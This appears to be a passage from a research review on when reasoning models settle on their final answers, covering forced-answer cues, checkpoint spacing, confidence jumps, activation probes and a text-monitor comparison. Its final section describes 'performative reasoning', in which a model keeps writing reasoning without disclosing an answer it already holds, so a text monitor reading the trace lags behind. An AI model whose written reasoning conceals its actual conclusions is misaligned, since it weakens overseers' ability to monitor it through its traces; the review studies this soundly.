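The experimenter lets the model write a complete trace and a final answer, then goes back over the trace:

1. Cut the trace at a checkpoint and remove everything after it.
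2. Add the marker that closes the thinking block, so that whatever comes next belongs to the reply.
3. Add an answer cue, a few words that leave only the answer to fill in.
4. Let the model complete the answer, up to a fixed number of tokens.
5. Check whether this forced answer matches the final answer.
6. Repeat at the next checkpoint. The settling point is the earliest checkpoint from which all the forced answers match.

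In the preprint *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) applied this procedure to Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight reasoning model with 9 billion parameters. The prompt asked for the answer in a LaTeX box, so the cue was "The final answer is" followed by the opening of a box, which the model had only to fill and close.

The experimenter records each forced answer but adds nothing from the test to the trace, so extra checkpoints take more computation without changing the reasoning.

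### Making the model stop reasoning

The answer cue is useful because models sometimes keep reasoning after the closing marker. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker partway through the traces of four models, at points chosen by two early-stopping methods. In some responses, the model continued reasoning inside the reply, including writing "Wait", until it wrote a second closing marker. Averaged over five question sets, this happened in 34 and 23 percent of QwQ-32B's responses under the two methods, and in 16 and 28 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen3-14B and a smaller distilled model, the rate stayed below 3 percent.

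The problem grew with the amount of reasoning removed. Under one of the methods, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model rarely wrote a second marker on MATH-500 when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but did so about 40 percent of the time when the cut removed more than nine-tenths. An experimenter who relied on the marker alone would therefore get the least trustworthy answers at the earliest checkpoints, and would credit the prefix with an answer that the model worked out afterwards.

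The extra reasoning affected the answers. When Koh and colleagues mostly suppressed it by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker, accuracy fell from 92 to 80 percent in the 99 MATH-500 responses where the 14-billion-parameter model had kept reasoning.

Combining a short token limit with a cue that opens the answer leaves little room for this. Lorup's forced answers took about 48 tokens each. A limit on the trace itself needs more care. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a 1,024-token limit cut traces off mid-thought and almost reversed the study's conclusion.

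The cue also has to suit the task. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced answers after every sentence on four kinds of task. For multiple-choice questions, their cue opened a data record in which the next token had to be an option letter. For numerical problems, it opened a box for the answer, and for choosing a software tool, it began a tool call and stopped just before the tool's name. Of the numerical problems, they kept only those whose correct answer is a single token, which makes the answer easy to read but excludes many problems.

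A poor answer format can make a model look undecided when it isn't. *ThinkLess* (2025) found that ending traces early lowered accuracy partly because some correct answers were malformed, and that correcting the format by hand recovered much of the loss. Discarding unreadable answers can also bias the results. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all", dropped 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces because at least one prefix gave no valid answer. Its curve for that model covers only the remaining traces, and the dropped ones may well have been less settled.

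### Answers that the cue creates

A cue forces an answer whether or not the model has reached one. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested how much the cue's wording matters by putting two different cues after the same prefixes. They used two open-weight models and three sets of mathematics problems, and collected 46,360 pairs of forced answers. The two cues produced different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16 percent of the time in the final third.

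The two cues differed in overall accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Mo and colleagues conclude that an early forced answer is often a placeholder, which the model gives because it was prompted to answer. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should have given that same answer to both cues.

A placeholder can also last for many checkpoints. On one MATH-500 problem, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave 37 at ten consecutive checkpoints, 64 tokens apart, before reaching the correct answer, 46. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which this model's forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on the value in 25 percent of the cases and had not yet converged in 57 percent, and that the other 19 percent were artifacts of the answer format. These cases came from a test that required only brief agreement, where placeholders are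 most common, so a stricter test would probably give different proportions.

A placeholder can distort the settling point only when it matches the final answer, because otherwise it counts as a mismatch. On a four-option question, a model that guessed at random would match its final answer a quarter of the time. If it guessed the same option at each early checkpoint and later reasoned its way to that option, the trace would appear settled from the start. An experimenter could prevent some of these errors by using two cues and accepting a checkpoint only if both give the final answer. Lorup used one cue, so the effect of a different wording on those results is unknown.

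Cues in other studies differ considerably in tone. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) added a sentence beginning "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer", which may be false. Given this cue after only the first quarter of the trace, models still gave nearly half of the answers they had originally got right. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) used "I'm out of time, I need to provide my final answer now", which implies that the work may be unfinished. Two such different cues probably don't always produce the same answer from the same prefix.

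How much the model may write when it answers also matters. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, let a model think until four forced answers in a row agreed, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Returning the agreed answer was 13.7 percentage points less accurate than letting the model keep thinking, while closing the thinking block and letting it write an ordinary reply was only 3.9 points less accurate. The roughly 10-point gap suggests that the model was still working on the problem as it wrote the reply. A bare forced answer shows what the model can answer immediately, and the model may do better with two lines of arithmetic first.

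Boppana and colleagues point out that even a short cue gives the model several more tokens to process before it answers, and it can use them to combine information from the whole prefix. The model can also copy an answer already in the prefix. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a completed chain of reasoning tends to take its answer from the answer text and doesn't retrace the steps. If a prefix ends with "so maybe 17", a model forced to answer may say 17 mainly because it was the last number available.

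Even with these problems, some correct answers can be forced only later in the trace. In the same paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5 percent of the cases it eventually got right. When an answer takes several calculations, the cue usually can't elicit it before the model has done them.

### One answer or many

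Lorup's forced answers use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. This gives a repeatable answer from a single run, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one. If the probability of the model answering 42 rather than 17 falls from 51 to 49 percent, the greedy answer changes to 17, just as it would if the probability had fallen from 99 to 1 percent.

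Greedy answers can also disagree with a final answer that was sampled at random. Suppose that near the end of a trace, the model would conclude 42 in 70 percent of continuations and 17 in the other 30, and the actual trace happened to end at 17. Every greedy answer might be 42, so the trace would count as settling only at its end. Sampling 20 forced answers at each checkpoint would show that the model could still give either answer.

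Finding this out doesn't always require drawing many answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that a forecasting model gave to its possible forced answers in a single pass with how often each answer came up in repeated sampling, and found a correlation of 0.982. That model answered with no reasoning at all, so the result may not carry over to a long trace cut off in the middle.

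### How often to cut

Lorup's scheme gives a 16,000-token trace seven checkpoints, one every 2,048 tokens up to 14,336, because it places none in the last 1,024 tokens. Each forced answer takes about 48 tokens, so the seven add about 336 tokens, or 2 percent of the trace. This assumes that the software stores its computations for the prefix, as Lorup's does. Otherwise the model has to reread the prefix at each checkpoint, a total of 57,344 input tokens.

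Closer spacing quickly increases the number of extra tokens. Mo and colleagues cut every 64 tokens and allowed 32 tokens per answer. On the same trace, that would mean 250 forced answers and up to 8,000 extra tokens, half the length of the trace. Drawing 20 answers at each of Lorup's seven checkpoints would take 6,720 extra tokens.

The saving reduces precision. A trace of 4,000 tokens has one checkpoint on Lorup's grid, so its settling point can only be recorded as 51 or 100 percent. A trace shorter than 3,072 tokens has none and counts as settling at the end, even if the answer was settled from the first line.

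In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) cut each trace after every sentence and took one greedy answer at each cut. They used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and reported the settling point as a share of the trace's sentences. The most common values were near zero on factual questions from Natural Questions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on AIME 2024 and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

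Trace length may explain much of the apparent conflict between Lorup's median of 0.36 and Liu and Wang's result. On MATH-500, Liu and Wang's model wrote about 1,960 tokens per problem, while Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 12,000 on comparable problems and presumably used many of them for checks. An average MATH-500 trace from Liu and Wang's model would be too short for even one of Lorup's checkpoints. The models also differ, and cutting the trace at every sentence detects brief changes of answer that widely spaced checkpoints miss.

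Such changes are common. Datta and colleagues found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, counting only cases where the model switched answers and switched back within a few sentences. They regard most of these as noise and remove them by smoothing, which counts a new answer only after it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. On AIME 2026 problems, smoothing cut the average number of changes per trace from 14.3 to 2.1 and raised the share of tokens after the last change from 16 to 33 percent.

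So the choice of how to handle noise doubled the result on those problems. Smoothing can fail at the end of a trace, where errors matter most. If the model corrects its answer in the last sentence, the new answer doesn't last long enough to count, and the smoothed record shows that the model had settled on the old one.

### When two answers count as the same

A program that compares answers character by character would count a switch from 0.5 to 1/2 as a change of answer, making the trace appear to settle later than it does. Lorup's program first converts answers to a standard form, so 0.5 matches 1/2, and "B" matches "(B)" and the text of option B. Two answers also match if the program scores both as correct. To check the program, Lorup gave it the known correct answer to each of 8,983 problems, and it accepted 8,833. Nearly all the failures came from badly formatted options in one question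 set.

Free-text answers need a looser rule for deciding whether they match. Datta and colleagues asked models to write search queries, then turned each query into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They treated two queries as equal if the cosine of the angle between their vectors was at least 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Because the method looks for the last change between neighboring checkpoints, under this rule a query could drift a long way in small steps without ever registering a change. For example, two successive shifts, each with a cosine of 0.9, can leave the first and third queries with a cosine of only 0.62. Exact matching doesn't have this problem, because if no neighbors differ, the first and last answers must be identical. Comparing every query directly with the final one would also avoid it.

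### The Qwen3.5-9B measurement

Lorup collected one trace for each of 3,551 problems, limiting each trace to about 32,000 tokens of thinking. The 1,276 problems in the "hard set" came from recent mathematics competitions, the harder part of the MATH collection, and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The "confirmation set" had 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and programming.

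| | Hard set | Confirmation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average thinking tokens per trace | 16,057 | 10,729 |
| Tokens before the settling point | 7,379 | 3,880 |
| Tokens after the settling point | 8,677 | 6,849 |
| Share of tokens after it, all traces | 54% | 64% |
| Share after it, finished with a correct answer | 65% | 67% |
| Share after it, finished with a wrong answer | 59% | 59% |
| Share after it, stopped by the token limit | 36% | 53% |
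| Median position of the settling point | 35% | 37% |

Across both sets, half of the traces settled within the first 36 percent of their thinking. The share of all tokens that come after the settling point is lower than you might expect from this, partly because long traces contribute more tokens to the total and traces that hit the limit tended to settle late. The "final answer" of a trace that hit the limit is itself a forced answer.

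Wrong answers also settled early. On both sets, 59 percent of the tokens in traces that ended with a wrong answer came after the model had settled on that answer. The model kept working for thousands of tokens without changing it. A long stretch of checking after an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

The last forced answer nearly always agreed with the final one. Lorup found that 88 percent of traces on the hard set and 83 percent on the confirmation set settled before the end. About 540 traces did not. Of these, 402 were too short to have a checkpoint, so at most about 140 traces, or 4 percent of the total, had a last forced answer that differed from the final one.

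Lorup argues that the measured share is smaller than the true one, because an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the checkpoint that first shows it, and because short traces count as having nothing after the settling point. Both effects do lower the measured share, but missing brief changes of answer between checkpoints raises it. The ten consecutive answers of 37 in Mo and colleagues' example spanned fewer than 640 tokens, so Lorup's grid could easily have skipped all of them. The size of this increase is unknown, so the 54 and 64 percent are best read as estimates for this grid, not as lower bounds.

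### The stated conclusion comes much later

Lorup also searched the same traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is", a boxed expression or "option C is correct", and recorded the first one after which every such statement gave the final answer. This is close to the stated conclusion defined earlier. On the hard set, half of Qwen3.5-9B's traces contained one before the end, and 8 percent of the thinking tokens came after it, compared with 54 percent when measured with forced answers.

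Lorup repeated the search on Concise-9B, a version of the model trained to write shorter traces, and on other question sets. Across all of them, a lasting statement came before the end in only 30 to 61 percent of traces, and 5 to 11 percent of the tokens came after it. A search for set phrases will miss conclusions worded differently, such as "so x has to be 5", so Lorup treats these shares as a lower bound.

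The statements were reliable when they appeared. On the hard set, 95 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers after the statement matched the final answer, but so did 76 percent of those before it. In most cases, then, the model could already have given its final answer well before it stated it as a conclusion. The other 5 percent of forced answers after the statement differed from the final answer even though the model did not change its stated conclusion, which suggests that the forcing procedure itself produces some stray answers.

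Tu and colleagues found the correct answer much earlier in the text, but they counted the first time it appeared in any form. A reader looking for the conclusion would place the answer at the end of the trace.

### Training the model to stop sooner

For Concise-9B, Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B to produce shorter traces. Lorup had the model answer each training problem four times, kept the two shortest correct responses, and trained it mainly on those, in two rounds. On the hard and confirmation sets, the average trace fell from 12,643 to 8,229 thinking tokens. The part after the settling point halved, accounting for 86 percent of the tokens saved, while the part before it shrank by 12 percent. Accuracy at the 32,000-token limit changed by at most 1 percentage point over all 8,983 test problems.

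The 86 percent figure depends somewhat on the checkpoint grid, because Concise-9B has about twice as many traces too short to reach a checkpoint as the other model, and all tokens in those traces count as coming before the settling point. On problems where both models finished naturally and wrote at least 4,096 tokens, the figure was 93 percent.

When Lorup let the traces that had hit the limit continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model, and 15 of those 25 were among the 279 competition problems. Some of the original model's longest traces reached a correct answer only after the limit was raised, and training on short successes had made Concise-9B less likely to write traces that long.

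### What text after the settling point can still do

A forced answer that equals the final answer shows that the later text didn't change the result. It doesn't show that the model could have safely skipped that text, because the experimenter identifies the settling point in hindsight. For example, a model might solve 100 problems, use 5,000 tokens to recheck each one, and correct a mistake in ten of them. In those ten traces, the settling point comes after the correction, so the rechecking counts as necessary. In the other 90, the rechecking comes after the settling point. The measurement would therefore place 90 percent of the rechecking after the settling point, yet a model that skipped all rechecking would get ten more problems wrong.

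Lorup's own figures show how much accuracy can improve with longer thinking. On the hard set, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 57 percent of problems when it had to answer by about 4,000 tokens, 68 percent by 16,000 and 73 percent by 32,000. Stopping each trace at its settling point would have kept accuracy at 73 percent, but that point can only be identified in hindsight. Lorup also tried stopping when consecutive forced answers agreed, which doesn't require hindsight, but this lowered accuracy.

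In the *VERS* experiment, too, further thinking helped most where the forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. On those questions, closing the thinking block was 7.1 percentage points less accurate than letting the model continue. Some of the model's later reasoning still corrected mistakes, even after four matching forced answers had made it look settled.

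## Whether the answer settles in one step, and how late it can be

Lorup's checkpoints were 2,048 tokens apart, too far to show whether a single sentence settled an answer or the model's confidence grew over several pages. Scalena and colleagues measured confidence after every sentence and concluded that the answer usually settles in one jump, well before the trace ends. Two other studies, one of additions and one of logic puzzles, found answers that were still unsettled much later in the trace.

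### The largest rise in the confidence curve

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, AIME 2025, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the logic-grid puzzles of ZebraLogic. They sampled 16 traces per question from gpt-oss-20b and 8 from each of the other models. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded p_i, the probability of the first token of the model's favored answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in p_i. The threshold halfway between the starting and final confidence separates the no-guess stage from mid-guesses (intermediate guesses) and final guesses, but is not used to find the boundary.

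In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence at most cuts was close to either its starting level or its final level. Across 3,119 of this model's traces, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9).

The jump can be located only to within one sentence, and some sentences are long. The researchers split traces at final punctuation, so several lines of algebra with no full stop count as one sentence, and a steady climb within them looks like a single step. They acknowledge that a model may settle on an answer partway through a sentence.

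The boundary often came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens for Gemma and after 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, but Boppana and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this.

These percentages can describe short stretches of text. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 306 tokens when the model went straight to its final guess, so a boundary at 43 to 68 percent of such a trace leaves about 100 to 175 tokens after it. By contrast, Lorup's Qwen3.5-9B wrote thousands of tokens after its answer had settled.

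Gemma's position on AIME 2025 is also based on few traces. Scalena and colleagues discarded 57 percent of its 90 traces, leaving 39, because different answers began with the same token. For example, Gemma sometimes wrote its answer as a sum, such as "21+56−7=70", which starts with the same token as an intermediate guess of 21.

### The traces left out

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right with no reasoning, and every trace where confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 between the empty prefix and the full trace. These filters select for reasoning that improved the answer, which is what they wanted to study, but they also affect what the results can show.

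The first filter removes many of the answers that settle earliest. It would probably exclude cases like Boppana and colleagues' "New World Order" trace, where a probe gave the chosen option more than 90 percent before any reasoning. The reported positions therefore apply to questions where the model needed its trace, and the average over all questions could well be earlier.

The second filter keeps only traces in which the model's confidence in the correct answer rises a lot overall. It would discard a trace that climbs gradually from 0.45 to 0.90, with no single rise above 0.05, because the total rise is only 0.45. A gradual climb from 0.10 to 0.90 would pass, so the filter alone can't explain why one rise was so much larger than the rest. But it does make the 4.6 ratio an estimate for traces where the model had a lot of confidence to gain.

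A rise of 0.5 in the correct answer's probability also requires that probability to end at 0.5 or more, so traces that settle on a wrong answer are nearly absent. Lorup found that such traces also settled early, but the forced answers were thousands of tokens apart, so it is still unknown whether wrong answers arrive in a single jump.

The filters probably removed a large share of the traces, because the researchers list 7,883 from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 alone, more than twice the number used to calculate the 4.6 figure.

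### Which answer the confidence belongs to

Scalena and colleagues define p_i in their main text as confidence in any answer, which is why the largest rise can fall at an intermediate guess, but in an appendix they define it as the probability of the final answer's first token. The appendix definition would fix this problem, but it conflicts with the rest of the method. If a model gives an intermediate guess of 17 a probability of 0.8, it can give the final answer, 42, at most 0.2, so a confident intermediate guess would usually count as no guess. The researchers found many intermediate guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, so they must have used the main-text definition at least for sorting the stages.

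On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b's answers at the boundary always matched its final answers, but this is only a mild test for misplaced boundaries because the model makes very few intermediate guesses on those problems. ZebraLogic would be a harder test because intermediate guesses were more common there than no guess, even when the researchers raised the threshold from halfway to 70 percent of the way up. Tracking the final answer's probability from the start would remove the doubt about misplaced boundaries.

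About 41 percent of the gpt-oss-20b traces analyzed on MATH-500 contained at least one intermediate guess above the threshold. These traces averaged 688 tokens, more than twice the length of the others. Two traces of the same problem usually shared most of their guesses. The median overlap, which is the number of shared guesses divided by the number that appeared in either trace, was 0.71. Scalena and colleagues interpret the guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises, though a second reading is possible.

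Some of these answers may be subtotals rather than hypotheses. A model that has just worked out 21 on the way to 70 may give 21 when forced to answer, without having treated it as a possible solution. Subtotals, like hypotheses, would recur across traces because different attempts at a problem often pass through the same quantities. In that case, the text before the boundary shows a calculation in progress, and the jump marks its last step.

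### Altering the numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces. They picked a fixed share of the numbers at random, moved each up or down by 1 to 5, and then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept the full trace and altered only numbers after the boundary.

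| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more in this test, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no later check or restatement to recover the answer from. When they altered the later numbers, the model still had an intact prefix, which was enough to give the answer by itself. Altering the prefix while keeping the tail would show how much of the difference comes from removing the later text, although the model could then copy the answer from the tail.

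The test also doesn't show how much of the earlier reasoning the answer depends on. Suppose a forced answer depended on only two numbers near the boundary, and changing either one spoiled it. The answer would then survive 0.8² = 64 percent of the time with 20 percent of the numbers altered and 0.5² = 25 percent of the time with half of them altered, close to the measured 61 and 27 percent. The real dependence is surely more complicated, but the results are compatible with the model taking its answer from the last line or two.

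When half of the later numbers were altered, 28 percent of the answers changed even though the prefix was intact. The later text can therefore affect the answer, although Scalena and colleagues call it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect. In an unaltered trace, it usually agrees with the answer and so doesn't change it, but when it points to a different number, the model sometimes follows it. A recheck that found a real mistake could change the answer in the same way. The researchers also warn against treating these tokens as useless, since they may help calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation.

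### Detecting the boundary from activations

Finding the boundary with forced answers takes one run per sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on each model's activations to recognize the three stages. The probe reads the activations at the last token of each sentence, along with a limited window of earlier ones, so it can run while the model is still writing. They trained it on half of the MATH-500 traces, using the stages found with forced answers as labels, and tested it on other MATH-500 traces and on the other three question sets. The probe "fires" when it classifies two sentences in a row as final guesses.

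| Model | Test questions | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay (share of trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other three sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| Gemma | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma | Other three sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
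| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

The detection rate probably counts a firing at any point from the boundary onward, although the researchers describe a detection as a firing at the boundary or within two sentences after it. On MATH-500, the detected, early and missing cases add up to about 100 percent for each model, which leaves no room for firings more than two sentences late. Under the two-sentence definition, Qwen3-14B's median delay of 19 percent of the trace would also be possible only if its traces were about ten sentences long. If the rate does include later firings, the probes usually detect that a model has passed its boundary but seldom find the sentence where it did so.

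Gemma's result is also uncertain. In an appendix, Scalena and colleagues report that the Gemma probe they selected had a detection rate of 95 percent on MATH-500, with no missed traces. Their main results give 62 percent, with a quarter of traces missed, and they don't explain the difference.

Probes trained on mathematics also worked on logic and science questions, which is some evidence that they had learned more than the wording of mathematical conclusions. But they reproduce any errors in the forced answers used as labels, so if a subtotal counted as an intermediate guess, the probe learned to treat it as one. The researchers also used the probes to stop traces early, with some loss of accuracy.

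### Additions that settle near the end

Dalton found that answers to addition problems settled much later. Dalton tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferred answers, and the final version after reinforcement learning. These models write their working in an ordinary reply, without a separate thinking block. Each version wrote a trace for 45 four-digit and 32 six-digit problems. Dalton then cut the traces at every heading, sentence or arithmetic step and made all three versions answer from each prefix.

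An answer counted as stable at a cut only if it was correct there and at every later cut. The ranges below cover combinations of problem length, the version that wrote the trace, and the version that answered.

| Position in the trace | Share of traces with a stable correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0–18.8% |
| 80% | 0–44.4% |
| End | 40.0–84.4% |

Many traces never settled under this rule, partly because Dalton kept those that ended in a wrong sum. This lowers the share settled at every position. Even in the best combination, fewer than half of the traces had settled four-fifths of the way through the text.

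To measure the dip in accuracy partway through a trace, Dalton ran a separate test on 100 two- and four-digit problems. The test compared answers given with no trace, two-thirds of a trace and a complete trace.

| Version answering | Version that wrote the trace | Correct with no trace | Correct after two-thirds | Correct after full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 99% | 19% | 89% |
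| First | Final | 99% | 22% | 96% |
| Final | First | 98% | 20% | 91% |
| Final | Final | 98% | 17% | 95% |

The geometric mean of the probability that the first version gave to the correct sum was 86 percent when it was given none of its own trace, 2.5 percent after a third of the trace, 0.1 percent after two-thirds and 31 percent at the end. The final 31 percent is well below the accuracy of 89 percent because a few near-zero probabilities sharply lower a geometric mean.

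The text could also permanently replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In ten problems, both versions gave the correct sum with no trace, but the first version's trace ended in a wrong sum. After reading that full trace, the first version repeated the wrong sum in all ten problems, while the final version repeated it in seven and gave the correct sum in three. An answer that the model can give before it starts writing is therefore not settled in any useful sense, because its own working can still change it.

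### Puzzles with several correct answers

A puzzle with more than one solution lets the model choose which one to give. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles in which five items each take one of five values. A list of facts rules out some pairings, leaving exactly two, four or six valid solutions. The prompt says any of them is acceptable.

The models nevertheless tended to repeat the same solution. On the six-solution puzzles, the most frequent one made up 58 to 72 percent of their valid answers. They could usually find the others. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models gave it 95 to 100 percent of the time on average, even if they rarely chose it without those facts.

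To see when a trace settled on its solution, the researchers took one trace for each of 24 puzzles per model, half with four solutions and half with six. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. They measured commitment as the share of continuations that reached the original trace's solution. The table gives the first cut at which the median share reached 90 percent. It also gives the average rise in commitment around the first trial assignment, where the model first tries a value it has not deduced, as in "Suppose E4 = V2".

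| Model | Four solutions | Six solutions | Rise around first trial (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% | 44 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50% | 70% | 18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% | 11 |

Judging from how widely each model's answers were spread, two fresh responses to the same six-solution puzzle would agree at least 37 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. The trace therefore has to raise agreement from somewhere near half to 90 percent, and for gpt-oss-20b this took most of the trace.

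These traces still have a noticeable step. Qwen3-1.7B's first trial assignment seems to settle much of the answer, while gpt-oss-20b's rise of 11 points has a confidence interval of 1 to 22, so the true rise might be quite small. Hou and Tang conclude that commitment builds up over much of the reasoning, with a step at the first trial. They call the analysis exploratory, and its cuts are a tenth of the trace apart, which is too coarse to show whether one sentence caused the step.

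### What could explain the difference

Part of the explanation may be the form of the answer. A competition problem often ends in one number, and the last line of the calculation produces all of it. The model has little of the answer available before that line but can copy the number from the text afterwards, which favors a sharp jump.

Column addition works differently because it produces the first digit of the answer last. To add 4,786 and 3,559, a model starts on the right with 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It then computes 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. The trace now contains the last two digits of 8,345, but a model forced to answer at this point has to begin with the 8, which depends on the leftmost column. It must either do the remaining columns without writing them down or give the answer it could have given at the start.

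The model seems to do neither reliably, perhaps because it relies heavily on the most recent text. Dalton blocked the model's attention to one step of its reasoning at a time and measured how much its predictions changed in later steps. The effect on the very next step was more than 60 times the effect on steps at least 11 places later. This would explain why an interrupted model may answer with the number it was working on.

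In the puzzles, the answer has five parts, and each choice restricts the others. A first trial can make one solution more likely without ruling out the rest, because the model may hit a contradiction and go back. The models could also produce few complete answers at the start. When Hou and Tang skipped the written reasoning and made the models fill in the solution at once, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points.

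The studies also selected different traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. That rule would exclude nearly all of the two- and four-digit addition problems on which Dalton's models did much worse partway through a trace. The addition results show that a class of traces outside that selection behaves differently, which doesn't contradict the jump that Scalena and colleagues found in the traces they kept.

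The method may matter too. gpt-oss-20b, the only model in both studies, reached its boundary at 43 to 68 percent of the trace with forced answers, but reached 90 percent agreement only at the 80 percent cut with continuations. The studies used different tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, but you'd expect a gap in this direction if the model would still revise some of its forced answers.

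A model can still change its answer after reaching high confidence, even when the experimenter uses forced choices throughout. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the preferred action of models that reason before each move. When confidence in that action was above 0.9, the model later switched its preference at least once in 8.9 percent of cases.

Averaging across traces can also make sudden jumps look gradual. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes confidence as rising gradually in traces where the reasoning is faithful, which seems to conflict with the idea that a single sentence settles the answer. But if confidence jumps from 0 to 1 in each of ten traces, at 10 percent of the first trace's length, 20 percent of the second's, and so on, the average rises steadily. Only the curves for individual traces can show whether confidence rose gradually or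 jumped.

The commitment point also tends to come later in longer traces. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the median was 32 percent of the way through the trace for the shortest quarter of traces and 60 percent for the longest quarter. The model had more to work out in the long traces, or took longer to work it out, and the text after the decision didn't grow in proportion. An average position from one set of problems may therefore not hold for another set that needs longer reasoning, even with the same model.

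## Reading the answer from the model's activations

A probe avoids the problems of the answer cue because it reads the activations from the model's ordinary run. But researchers have to train it, and it may pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for the coming answer, a researcher collects complete traces, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with the option the model eventually chose. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which reads a single token. It multiplies that token's activations, h, by a table of weights, W, adds a constant for each option, b, and converts the totals into probabilities:

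p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on questions not used in training.

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and tested them on 528 held-out questions. During training, they cut the traces at random points so that one probe would work at any length. They scored each probe by its average accuracy over all positions in a trace. The best linear probe for DeepSeek-R1 scored 32 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four options.

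Their explanation is that no single token reliably holds the answer. If a trace contains "so B fits best" and then turns to the date of a treaty, the activations at the date may carry little information about option B. A probe that reads only that token would then miss the answer.

An attention probe uses the activations from all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to rely on. In its simplest form, it gives each token a score, q·h, where q is another learned list of weights. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and the probe predicts the option from the average activation, weighted by those shares. If four tokens score 0, 0, 3 and 0, the third gets a share of 87 percent and the others get about 4 percent each. On R1's activations, the attention probe scored 88 percent.

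Some of the difference may come from tuning, because both probes used training settings chosen for the attention probe. With a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) 100 times smaller, the attention probe itself scored only 25.5 percent, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. Boppana and colleagues also compared settings and layers by their accuracy on the test questions, which probably makes the best figure slightly too high.

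As a control, they trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28 percent. This control can't show whether the successful probe reads out an answer already present in the activations, as they conclude, or works one out itself. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe capable of solving the questions would fail. The comparison between layers is more informative. Probes on R1's first layers did poorly, and accuracy rose sharply at about layer 20, although the early layers had received the same words.

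### Probe, forced answer and text monitor compared

Boppana and colleagues then compared the attention probe with forced answers and a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor read each prefix and predicted which option the model would choose, or returned "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one. The prediction target for all three methods was the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

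On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor's accuracy started low and rose to match theirs. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing out reasoning without disclosing an answer it is already confident in.

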